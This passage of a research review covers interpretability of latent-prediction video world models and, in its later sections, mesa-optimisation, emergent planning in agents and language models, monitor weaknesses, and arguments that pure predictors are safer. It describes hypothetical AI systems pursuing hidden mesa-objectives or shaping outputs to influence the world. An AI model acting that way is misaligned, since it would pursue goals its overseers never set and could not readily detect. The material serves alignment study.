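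The same angles support modularity if modularity means separation. If direction and plausibility lie in perpendicular subspaces, someone could change one without directly changing the linear readout of the other. A variable can be separate from others even if it takes up 40 dimensions. This separation may be unremarkable, though, because two small sets of directions in a 1,024-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular by chance.

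None of this supports the claim that latent prediction produces more modular representations than pixel reconstruction. The comparison with VideoMAE-v2 measures how readable each quantity is at each layer, and on that measure the giant version resembles V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues report the subspace, attention and steering tests only for V-JEPA 2. Latent prediction may produce the transition in smaller networks, since the Large V-JEPA 2 had it and the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models didn't reliably show it. Joseph and colleagues note that differences in training data could also explain this. The representations in the best-studied latent-prediction model look less like a set of reusable physical variables than its advocates might have hoped, but nobody has yet run the same tests on a matched model trained on pixels.

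### Steering plausibility in VideoMAE

A later experiment appears to contradict the finding that steering needs dozens of dimensions. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports controlling physical plausibility in a small VideoMAE with a single vector. Alam fitted a linear probe to IntPhys clips, scaled its weight vector to length 1, and added α times the scaled vector to every patch's latent. The estimated probability that a test clip was impossible rose to 1 at α = 5 and fell to about 0 at α = −5.

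However, the probe that measured the effect was the one that had supplied the vector. If f is the average latent, the probe's score after steering is

w · (f + αv) + b = (w · f + b) + α‖w‖

where b is a constant. The score has to rise when α is positive and large enough, whatever w represents. Alam also found that adding the vector after the probed layer had no effect, and takes this as evidence that the physics is localised there. A change to a later layer can't affect a reading taken earlier, so this would also be true of any vector. Adding it at earlier layers did change the reading, which is more informative, but it shows only that the change persisted as far as the probe.

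The probe was fairly weak, with 70.1% accuracy at the best layer. Accuracy was already 69.8% at the first layer, so this VideoMAE shows no sharp transition, much like the small models that Joseph and colleagues tested. Repeatedly removing the probe's direction brought accuracy close to chance after two or three rounds, compared with about 20 for V-JEPA 2. A probe that starts only 20 points above chance has less accuracy to lose, so the faster drop doesn't show that VideoMAE stores plausibility more compactly.

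The two steering results are compatible because they concern different variables and different tests. Plausibility is a yes-or-no label, so moving one probe's score is enough to reverse it. Direction is an angle that V-JEPA 2 stores redundantly, and Joseph and colleagues counted steering as successful only if a probe not used in the steering could read the new value. A fair comparison would steer plausibility in both model families and check the result with a separate probe or, preferably, with the model's own predictions.

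Alam reports an angle of 90° between plausibility and left–right motion, and angles of 76–86° between the probes for the three kinds of violation. With 768 dimensions and only 216 training clips, unrelated vectors would give similar angles. The results are compatible with separation in VideoMAE, but they don't show that pixel training produced it.

### Object slots trained on pixels or features

If training doesn't reliably produce modules, a designer can build them in. The most common design is Slot Attention (Locatello et al., 2020). An encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. The network then starts with a few more vectors, called slots, and divides each patch among them according to how well it matches each slot. The shares for a patch add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The network updates each slot from the patches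 assigned to it and repeats the process a few times.

A decoder turns slot k into its own picture ŷₖ and a mask mₖ, which gives the slot's weight at each position. The output is

y = Σₖ mₖŷₖ

and the original version of Slot Attention compares this with the pixels of the image. Nothing in the loss mentions objects. Giving each object a slot is an efficient way to rebuild an image of plain coloured blocks, because one slot can describe a whole block. It is less efficient for a hedge, or for a person in a patterned shirt.

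Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, found that slots trained to reconstruct pixels divided real photographs into regions that had little to do with the contents. Starting from an encoder pretrained with DINO didn't help, and the slots produced striped masks. Their system, DINOSAUR, kept the slots but had the decoder reconstruct a frozen DINO network's features of the image instead of its pixels. With that change, many slots corresponded to objects or groups of similar objects.

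Seitzer and colleagues also tried features from networks trained in other ways, and those results complicate the apparent advantage of latent targets. In the next table, the first score measures how well the masks separate foreground objects, and the second measures how closely they overlap with the true outlines. Perfect masks would score 100 on both.

| Source of the target features | How the source learned | Separation of objects | Overlap with outlines |
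|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Matching views of an image | 40.9 | 27.9 |
| MoCo-v3 | Contrastive learning | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| MSN | Matching masked and whole views | 40.7 | 27.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | Rebuilding pixels | 37.7 | 28.1 |

Features from a masked autoencoder worked nearly as well as the others. Slots therefore work better with a target that is more uniform within an object than raw pixels are, and a network trained on pixels can supply one. A simple decoder that handled each slot independently separated individual objects better, while a more powerful one that decoded all the slots together tended to put related objects, such as several people, in one slot.

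### Hiding whole objects

DINOSAUR learns from still images, while *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses slots to predict how objects move and interact. Its encoder is frozen, so the slots come from earlier training. While the predictor trains, some objects' past states are hidden, except for the first, which identifies the missing object. The predictor estimates the hidden states and all the future ones, and the loss is again the squared distance between predicted and actual latents.

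Suppose the rolling ball hits another ball. If the predictor is given the first ball's path, it can mostly continue that path, but if the path is hidden, it has to infer what happened from the second ball's movements.

The approach helped on CLEVRER, a set of simulated collisions with questions about them. Nam and colleagues trained a separate question-answering network on the trajectories that each model produced. Some questions were counterfactual, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent. With no objects hidden, the network answered 47.7% of these correctly. Hiding four of the seven slots raised this to 68.8%. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots raised the score from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

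Nam and colleagues prove that the best predictor of a hidden object must use whichever other objects carry information about it. They use "causal" loosely and don't claim that the method recovers true causes. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that hiding a slot doesn't change the recorded events, and instead adds rollouts that differ only in the action taken.

On Push-T, simply replacing DINO-WM's patches with slots cut its success rate from 91.3% to 60.7%. Predicting all the missing slots jointly, instead of one step at a time, raised it to 76.0%, and hiding past states raised it to 88.7%. The final model described a scene with about 1% as many numbers as DINO-WM and planned more than eight times faster. Judging by these figures, built-in modules were of little use until the training task changed.

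Better slots seem to remove much of that need. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) replaced the slot encoder with one that kept each object in its own slot more consistently. Without hiding any objects or receiving the robot's own position as an input, their model succeeded 84.7% of the time on Push-T, compared with 85.3% for the full Causal-JEPA method, which had both additions and the weaker slots. Hiding objects helped only when the slots were weak and the model also received the robot's position, so they suspect that the model had learned a shortcut through that input instead of learning how objects interact. They tested control tasks, so this doesn't explain the gains on CLEVRER.

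Nazirjonov and colleagues also trained models on slots from different stages of the encoder's training. On Push-T, planning success had a correlation of about 0.95 with slot quality, although the gains levelled off once the slots were good. When objects changed colour or appearance, planning with slots wasn't clearly more robust than planning with DINO-WM's patches. Both kinds of model rely on frozen pretrained features, which the researchers consider the main source of that robustness.

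### A compartment for physical variables

Phys-JEPA divides the latent by kind of information instead of by object. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Phys-JEPA*, apply it to forecasts of weather, electricity use and traffic. Each latent has a physical part and a residual part:

z = [z_phys, z_res]

A small network G reads known variables q, such as temperature and pressure, from the physical part. One loss requires G(z_phys) to match q now and in the forecast, and another requires the predicted change to match the observed change. The residual part can hold anything else that helps, and a version of SIGReg applies only to it.

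In Phys-JEPA, the physical part of the latent gets its meaning from the labels rather than from latent prediction. The loss also allows the residual part to store the temperature, so training doesn't guarantee the separation that the names imply. Phys-JEPA isn't a JEPA in the strict sense, because it also decodes its latents and trains on the error of the resulting forecast.

Phys-JEPA's results are mixed. Compared with ordinary supervised training, it lowered 24-step forecast error by 1.7% on weather and 2.7% on traffic but raised it by 0.8% on electricity. These main experiments used one training run per setting. In a shorter check with two runs, Phys-JEPA did worse than the supervised model on traffic, and the readout from its physical part had a correlation of only 0.04 with the traffic variable it was supposed to represent. Nie and colleagues attribute some of the weak results to the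 traffic and electricity variables, which are rough summaries rather than quantities governed by a known law.

### Does the objective or the architecture do the work?

Looking for objects in networks that have no slots is one way to isolate the effect of the objective. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Always answering "no" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe was right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2, 84.2% on a network trained with ImageNet labels, 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and only 76.3% on a masked autoencoder. All four networks are vision transformers, so most of the difference must come from their training.

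The training objective may well explain the difference, though the training data differed too. Li and colleagues suggest that matching two views of a scene rewards features that stay the same across an object. They also found that removing the same-object signal from a network's activations made the network worse at other tasks, which suggests that it uses the signal. But none of the networks was a JEPA that predicts hidden regions, and the two that learned from labels or captions also did well, so the result is clearer evidence of a weakness in masked autoencoders than of a strength in latent prediction.

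This grouping is also much looser than a set of slots. According to *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), the signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens as they get further apart, and it often groups separate objects of the same class. In that paper too, the signal was near chance in a masked autoencoder. But DINOSAUR's slots found objects almost as well from a masked autoencoder's features as from DINO's. Those features must contain enough information to separate objects, even if a probe comparing two patches doesn't detect it, and training with slots pushes the network to extract it.

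*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) comes closest to testing both factors together. Its model learns slots and their dynamics directly from images, with no decoder. It predicts each slot's next state and also combines the slots into a single latent for the whole scene, which it predicts as in LeWM. For comparison, Donninelli and Panizon built OC-RGB, which has the same number of slots and the same planner but reconstructs pixels instead of predicting the whole-scene latent. The table gives planning success rates, with LeWM's taken from earlier work.

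| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| OC-RGB, planning with slots | 99.8% | 84.7% | 81.0% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
| GOLeWM, planning with one latent | 89.8% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| LeWM, planning with one latent | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 67.3% | 79.8% |

Replacing pixel reconstruction with latent prediction raised the average by about 11 points. Planning with slots instead of a single latent, within the same trained model, raised it by about 10. Slots and latent prediction therefore seem to matter about equally here, mostly in the two tasks that involve moving an object. The comparison of objectives is imperfect because Donninelli and Panizon had to stop the slot-prediction error from adjusting OC-RGB's encoder to keep training stable, and this may have reduced OC-RGB's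 accuracy.

Planning success also doesn't measure modularity. Both models are trained with an extra contrastive loss that encourages each slot to attend to the same kind of content in every image. Removing this loss from GOLeWM made the slots' masks worse, so the clean division into objects partly depends on a loss unrelated to the choice between pixels and latents. Even with this loss, the slots varied between training runs. In Push-T, one slot always followed the pusher, but the slots for the block covered anything from a small patch to most of it.

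A slot-based architecture guarantees separate slots, but putting one object in each requires a suitable target and sometimes further losses. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which predicts how the masks of a fixed set of slots will move, likewise notes that its slots aren't guaranteed to correspond to physical objects. Even a slot that holds exactly one ball can mix the ball's speed, colour and direction in each of its numbers, as a single latent for the whole scene can.

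## How people can inspect a model that produces no pictures

Even when a model keeps each object in its own slot, the slot is a list of numbers that someone has to interpret. *Inspectability* is a person's ability to find out what a model represents and to catch its errors. These two abilities don't always go together. A viewer can see that a generated ball has passed through a wall without knowing which part of the latent encodes the ball, and a researcher who does know may still miss the error.

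People often argue that pixel models are easier to inspect because anyone can watch their predictions. Liu (2026) argues in *Probing the Latent World* that JEPAs lack this visual check.

### What a generated video reveals

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested how far people can trust their judgment of a video model from watching its output. They filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles, and then filmed each one again. A video generator received up to three seconds of the event, or a single frame, and had to produce the next five seconds. Their Physics-IQ score compares the generated and real videos on where, when and how much things move, as well as on pixel values. A score of 100 means the generated videos match the real ones as closely as the second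 filming does.

They also measured realism by having another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, try to pick the generated video out of a pair. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos by this measure, since Gemini identified them only 55.6% of the time and guessing would give 50%. But Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0. The highest, 29.5, went to a version of VideoPoet whose videos Gemini identified 77.3% of the time.

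Across the eight models, realism and physics had no significant correlation (r = −0.46, p = 0.249). With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have been significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots, which isn't a physics error. The results still show that a realistic video can be physically wrong.

In one test, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Runway Gen 3 generated a video in which a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it. A viewer would notice this error but couldn't tell what caused it. The model might represent water badly, or it might represent water well and add a candle because matches so often light candles in its training videos. Everything before the decoder is as hard to interpret in such a generator as in a JEPA.

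Even visible errors can be hard to measure. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the Physics-IQ benchmark and found unclear text descriptions for 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected these, changed the scoring and tested six newer generators. The new ranking agreed only moderately with the old one (Kendall's τ = 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings). Better descriptions alone raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the camera no longer moved when it should have stayed still. On the corrected benchmark, the six models scored between about 25 and 35, though a single run of Sora 2 from October 2025 had reached about 41.

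### Turning latents back into pictures

Researchers can add a decoder to a JEPA after training it. They freeze the encoder, train the decoder to rebuild frames from its latents, and then use the decoder to turn the predictor's forecasts into pictures. Since the encoder doesn't change, the latents still lack whatever the original training left out, and the decoder has to guess those details. If the latent doesn't record where the ball is, a decoder trained with a squared error would draw only a faint smear. One trained to produce sharp images would draw a crisp ball in some plausible place, which is worse for inspection because a viewer could think the position came from the latent.

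Liu calls this the *attribution problem*. A component with its own training can add content that the encoder never recorded. For example, a language model attached to an encoder can write a fluent description based mostly on what scenes usually contain.

One safeguard is to move only the ball in the input and see whether the ball in the decoded picture moves to match. If it does, the latent must contain the ball's position, because the decoder receives nothing else. If it doesn't, the decoder may be too weak. Forecasts need a further check, because the predictor can output latents unlike any the decoder was trained on. Decoding the latent of the real future frame as well gives a fairer comparison, since any detail the decoder always adds will appear in both pictures.

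Another method is to look up a forecast's *nearest neighbours*, the real frames whose latents are closest to it. Klindt and colleagues did this to view the paths between a start and a goal in their robot-arm experiment. Every image this returns is real, but it contains details that the latent may not specify, such as the exact position of every leaf. Comparing ten neighbours helps identify these details. If the ball is in the same place in all ten but the leaves differ, the latent probably encodes the ball and not the leaves. The method only works if the collection contains scenes like the forecast, so it's least useful for an event that nobody has filmed.

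### Prediction error as an alarm

Prediction error can reveal a problem without any picture, although it also changes for reasons unrelated to physics. *Probing LeWM*, an informal blog post from April 2026, gives a small example using LeWorldModel on Push-T. The author slid a red rectangle across the scene from step 5 to step 15 and measured surprise as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual latents. Surprise jumped when the rectangle appeared, peaked around steps 8 to 10 and returned to normal after it left.

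When the predictor's recent input frames also contained the rectangle, surprise fell back sooner. The author sees this as adaptation, but it would be a weakness in a safety monitor, because the alarm could stop while the strange object was still there. People also can't tell what is wrong from the size of the error.

The same post shows how to find the point where a forecast stops being useful. The average distance between predicted and actual latents rose from about 0.1 after one step to about 0.8 after ten. Replacing the real actions with actions from other recordings made the forecasts clearly worse for the first five steps or so, but had almost no effect beyond ten. The later forecasts therefore hardly depended on what the agent did. A viewer could easily miss this in a decoded video if every frame still showed a plausible arm and block.

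People can also use latent models to check pixel models. Rädsch and colleagues note that one research group has used V-JEPA 2 as a reward signal to make generated videos more physically plausible.

### Eight symbols for V-JEPA 2

Liu tried to avoid the attribution problem by translating V-JEPA 2's latents into discrete symbols without labels. The data were 48 short videos of five actions: archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. The frozen encoder turned each video into 1,568 vectors. Liu trained a small network to compress these vectors and assign each one to the nearest of eight learned codes. This turns a video into a sequence of symbols that people can count and compare. By the end of training, five of the eight codes were in use.

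Liu then compared pairs of actions chosen to differ in one physical respect: archery and bowling in grip, kite flying and high jumping in object shape, and marching and archery in timing. For each pair, Liu measured the mutual information between a video's most common symbol and the action it shows. Liu reports 0.036 bits for grip, 0.036 for shape and 0.117 for timing. These values are probably in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), because the symbol frequencies in the paper give 0.052, 0.052 and 0.169 bits. In either unit the values are small, since a symbol that always distinguished two equally common actions would carry 1 bit.

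The same symbol was the most common for all five actions. Each action had only nine or ten videos, so the 10% or so of bowling videos that had a different main symbol amount to one video, compared with none for archery. About three marching videos had a different main symbol, which is still not a statistically significant difference. Liu's tests gave very small p-values because they treated patches within a video as independent observations, a problem Liu acknowledges.

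Liu interprets the shared symbol as a sign that V-JEPA 2 has learned physics common to all the actions. It could also mean that eight codes are too few. The symbols may also reflect scenery, since the actions have different backgrounds, with archery outdoors and bowling indoors. The control, which used random noise as input, can't rule this out. Running the same videos through an untrained encoder would show how much of the difference comes from training.

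### Sparse autoencoders on video models

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, uses a much larger vocabulary and lets several items describe each latent at once. It is an autoencoder for a network's activations instead of for pixels. Given an activation vector x, it computes

z = TopK(ReLU(Wx + b))

x̂ = Dz + c

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖². W, b, D and c are learned, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The vector z has far more entries than x, but only k of them are active at a time. The hope is that each entry, called a feature, will respond to one recognisable thing, so that a person can name it by looking at the clips that activate it most.

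*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to V-JEPA 2's latents for 5,000 eight-second clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Half of the clips showed an object changing state, for example in its shape or texture. The SAE had 16,384 features, with 32 active for each vector. It accounted for 71% of the variance in the latents, so someone who looks only at the features will miss anything in the other 29%.

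A linear probe on the SAE features detected state changes with an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.702 for a probe on the original latents. However, the SAE probe had 16 times as many inputs, and both figures come from a single split of the data.

To find features worth naming, Tjitrahardja ranked them by how much more active they were around the start of a state change than at other times, then watched five clips for each of the top ten. Five features had a recurring pattern, such as a hand repositioning an object, and the other five were ambiguous. This method makes hand-related descriptions likely, because activation peaked near a state change in all the chosen clips, and a hand is usually touching something then. The timing of a feature's peak correlated only weakly with the timing of the change (at most 0.15). Tjitrahardja calls the descriptions tentative and didn't test whether changing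 a feature would have any effect.

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to comparing the two kinds of training. They trained SAEs on VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, and on DINOv2, which doesn't. Their consistency score measures the similarity among the clips that most activate a feature. The table also shows how well a linear probe recognised actions and how often the top result of a text search was the right kind of clip.

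| Measure | DINOv2 | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature consistency, using the model's own latents | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Feature consistency, using CLIP's latents | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Action recognition, original latents | 17.4% | 29.2% |
| Action recognition, SAE features | 20.2% | 32.4% |
| Text search, original latents | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Text search, SAE features | 13.0% | 25.6% |

VideoMAE's features seem far more consistent than DINOv2's when similarity is measured in each model's own latents, but the gap disappears when CLIP is used for both. On this evidence, neither kind of training gives features that are easier to name. All the CLIP scores were almost identical, though, and a score for randomly chosen clips is needed to tell whether 0.68 is high. VideoMAE's lead in recognition and search isn't clear evidence for its kind of training either, because it had trained on videos from the same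 dataset, while DINOv2 had trained on still images.

Two of their other results apply to SAEs in general. In a control, they gave an SAE a random decoder that was never trained. It reconstructed the latents much less well, but a probe on its features was about as accurate (19.6%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary SAE). Good probe scores, including those for state changes, are therefore little evidence that the features are meaningful. They also found that features flicker. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in one frame, vanish in the next and return two frames later, so a person can't reliably use it to follow the hand. Adding a loss that rewards stable features reduced the flicker but made the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

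*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) names the latents of image encoders by linking them to concepts from a language model's SAE. On average, about eight concepts were active per image for I-JEPA, nine for DINOv2 and five for CLIP. A higher count doesn't mean the names are right, and the attribution problem applies here too because the vocabulary comes from the language model.

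### Changing a feature to see what happens

Editing a feature is a stronger test than naming it, because the name may fit even if the feature has no effect. Edits are easier to check in generators, where the result appears in the ordinary output. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses SAE features to steer the images that Stable Diffusion generates. *EraseSAE* (2026) uses them to remove chosen concepts from the output of text-to-video diffusion models, and reports that nobody had previously tried SAEs on such models. A JEPA produces no pictures, so someone who edits one has to add a separate way of reading the result.

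*A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, another informal blog post, describes editing the encoder of LeWorldModel on Push-T to move the arm or the block. To check the edits, the author trained small networks to read the arm's position and the block's position and angle from the latent, and a decoder to confirm that the edited latents still produced coherent scenes. The small networks were accurate on unedited frames, with an R² of at least 0.984.

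The simplest method, which worked best, was to fit a linear probe for the arm's position and add its weight vector to the activations. This moved the arm smoothly by 60 to 340 pixels, according to the readouts. Copying activations from a frame with the arm further left also worked, as long as the block had the same angle in both frames. Changing individual SAE features failed. Of the five features most closely linked to the block's vertical position, three mainly tracked something else.

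No method moved the block without moving the arm nearly as much. The author attributes this to the block moving only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to learn to separate the two. That is plausible but untested. The limitation may instead lie in the editing methods, because the readouts distinguished the two positions very accurately. The author suggests retraining on frames with the arm and block placed independently, which would help settle the question.

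The post also found that a quantity can be readable many layers before it is editable. A linear probe could read much of the block's horizontal position from the first of the encoder's 12 layers, but selective edits worked only in the last few. A single vector was enough to move the arm, even though its position was spread over about 21 directions, whereas changing the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2 took dozens of dimensions. The author did not include the predictor in the tests, so it is unclear whether LeWorldModel's forecasts would change to match the edits.

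### Ruthenis's case for reading the world model

Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that tools that let people fully read and edit an advanced AI's world model would be enough to make the AI safe, even if people couldn't read or edit its plans or values. Designers want an AI to care about abstract things such as human wellbeing, but they can usually train it only on measurements that stand in for them. If they could find the concept itself in the world model, they could use it as the training target, either to retrain the AI or to train a new decision-making system on top of the world model alone.

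Ruthenis also argues that, of the parts of an AI that would be sufficient to read, the world model is the easiest. One reason is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that efficient concepts are largely features of the world, so different minds will arrive at the same ones. Another is that every other part of the AI has to use the world model, which should push the world model towards a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole world model at once. Ruthenis expects no such format inside an AI's values or habits, which people would have to interpret one by one.

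Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from existing AI is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave the new location when asked about the tower but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If the model had a unified world model, the edit would have changed both answers. Ruthenis suggests that researchers may have failed to find the unified model, or that one forms only in more capable systems.

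The video models also show little sign of a single readable format. V-JEPA 2 stores direction redundantly, and half of the state-change features Tjitrahardja examined had no clear meaning. These systems are far simpler than the ones Ruthenis has in mind, so this is weak evidence against his argument. However, the world model in JEPAs used for planning is already a separate network that nobody has to locate first, which is one property Ruthenis hopes for.

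One reader of the essay objected that two agents can share a world model and want different things. Ruthenis agrees, and replies that the world model supplies the target while a later training step would make an agent pursue it. This moves much of the difficulty into that later step. Another reader expected people to find concepts for objects such as chairs in the model, but doubted that it would contain anything as abstract as human values. Ruthenis is also unsure about human values, and puts more hope in narrower targets such as *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction. A third reader worried about a scheme that appears to work but doesn't, since people might rely on it when failure would do the most harm.

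The objection most relevant to latent prediction is that training may leave concepts out. A commenter argued that, depending on how it was trained, a world model may contain several rough versions of a human concept or none, so people can't choose good targets by reading a finished model. Ruthenis accepts that an AI will learn only the concepts it has a use for, but expects the important ones to be among them. Pendharkar's random corner patch is a small counterexample. It determined the agent's reward, yet the JEPA's latent hardly encoded it until Pendharkar changed the training objective.

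## Whether prediction training rewards goal-directed computation

Ruthenis hoped that designers could take an AI's world model and build a new decision-making system on top of it. That plan is safest if the world model doesn't pursue goals of its own. Training a network only to predict recorded video never rewards it for making anything happen, which is some reason to expect that it won't pursue goals, though a weaker one than it seems. This reasoning applies slightly differently to predicting pixels and predicting latents.

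### Three meanings of goal-directed

If a child runs after the rolling ball, a network that forecasts the next second well probably encodes what the child is trying to do. Liu notes that V-JEPA 2 is good at anticipating human actions, so it may well encode something like this. But this is *representing a goal* that belongs to the child, just as a network can represent the ball's speed.

The network might also *search*. It could generate several paths the child might take, compare them, and output the one that reaches the ball soonest, though this output would still be only a forecast of the child's path.

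*Pursuing an outcome* means producing an output because of what it will cause. For example, a network would be doing this if it forecast an accident because the warning would make someone stop the traffic, which would make the street easier to predict. Most safety worries concern this last kind of goal-directedness. A network can have either of the other two kinds without it.

### Mesa-optimisation

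*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Most neural networks may also do no searching themselves. If training does produce a network that searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser* and call its internal objective the *mesa-objective*.

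The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door is red. The agent may learn to search for routes to red things, which works only while the doors are red.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training would favour an internal search. Training has P units of optimisation to spend, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different strategy. Building a search of strength x into the network costs f(x), and training divides what is left among the N situations. Each situation then benefits from a total of

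(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P = 100 and f(x) = x², for example, the best x is 1 when there are two kinds of situation, so the network relies almost entirely on ready-made rules. When there are twenty, the best x is 10, and the whole budget goes into search. Varied environments therefore favour search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely with pressure towards compact solutions, memory that carries over between steps, and tasks that involve predicting people, and less likely with a penalty on running time.

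### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent

Good play alone can't establish that a network searches, because search is part of its internal computation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) developed a three-stage test. They applied it to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward over 250 million steps and has no separate world model. It runs three rounds of computation before each move.

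The first experiment used linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board alone.

These predictions changed while the agent was computing. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the extra computation made the routes more accurate.

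Finally, they edited the agent's plan in levels built with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits that used random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
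|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits are the strongest evidence because they changed the agent's behavior over a whole level, not just a probe's output. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of individual examples in which a route improved.

Even if a network contains a search, that search may not control its output. Earlier research found that a chess network represents later moves in a puzzle's solution and uses them to choose its next move. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors can override this look-ahead.

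### Planning in networks trained to predict

The Sokoban agent learned from reward, but networks that learn by prediction can plan too, at least in text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) counts a language model as planning if one of its internal features encodes a word or symbol that the model will write later, and if suppressing that feature early on removes that word or symbol and changes the text leading up to it.

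Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Just before the model wrote a comma, one of its internal features already encoded the "1" that would select the second element several symbols later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Gemma showed no planning on a rhyming task and chose its rhyme only at the last word. An earlier study had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme in advance on that task.

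The version of Gemma without instruction tuning also planned, though less effectively. So ordinary text prediction seems to be enough to produce some planning, perhaps because people planned much of the text in the training data. The comparison slightly favors the tuned version, because Nainani and colleagues kept only problems it could solve. The plans concern the text to come, not its effect on a reader.

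The closest evidence from video comes from Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky's *Video Models Reason Early* (2026). They gave video generators a picture of a maze and asked for a video of an elf walking to a gift without stepping into a lake. One of the generators, Wan2.2-14B, starts from random noise and removes it in 40 steps. On the smallest mazes, the elf's route after five of these steps was already 93% similar to its final route. Newman and colleagues call this early plan commitment.

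The generator may commit to a route early without searching for it. Adding fresh noise partway through changed the route much less than starting again from different noise, so the initial noise largely determines the route. On the smallest mazes, a random attempt succeeded 40.7% of the time. When an external program scored many early routes and kept the best two, the success rate rose to 90.7%. The program would probably have raised the success rate less if the generator had already been comparing routes itself.

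When a route was too long to fit in the video, Wan sometimes moved the gift next to the elf or made a second elf appear beside the gift. Newman and colleagues interpret this as preserving the aim of the task while breaking its rules. But training videos probably show people finishing what they start more often than not, and a model that has learned this pattern would also generate an elf with a gift. Testing whether Wan uses search would require editing its activations, as in the Sokoban study, which Newman and colleagues didn't do.

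### The argument that a pure predictor is safer

Networks that learn to predict can therefore plan internally. The case for their safety is that nothing in their training rewards them for influencing the world:

1. The training data are recordings that exist before training starts.
2. The network's outputs don't change those recordings, or any that it will learn from later.
3. Training adjusts the network only to reduce its error on those recordings.
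4. So influence over the world never improves the network's score.
5. Training is unlikely to produce a complicated ability that never improves the score.

Steven Byrnes defends a version of this in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. He uses *postdiction* to mean guessing something already settled, such as an answer printed at the back of a book. By this definition, most predictive training is postdiction. A masked autoencoder and V-JEPA guess the content of regions that a camera has already recorded, and so does a model that forecasts the next frame of an old clip. When someone forecasts a train's arrival time and later learns from the mistake, however, the forecast could affect when the train arrives.

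Byrnes also argues that the training method matters. Backpropagation, the standard method, works out how each weight affects the error through the network's intended calculations. Suppose a network's activity happened to disturb the computer's memory and corrupt the stored answer in a way that reduced the error. A trial-and-error method would keep this behavior, but backpropagation would be as likely to lose it as to keep it, because it wouldn't trace the improvement to the disturbance.

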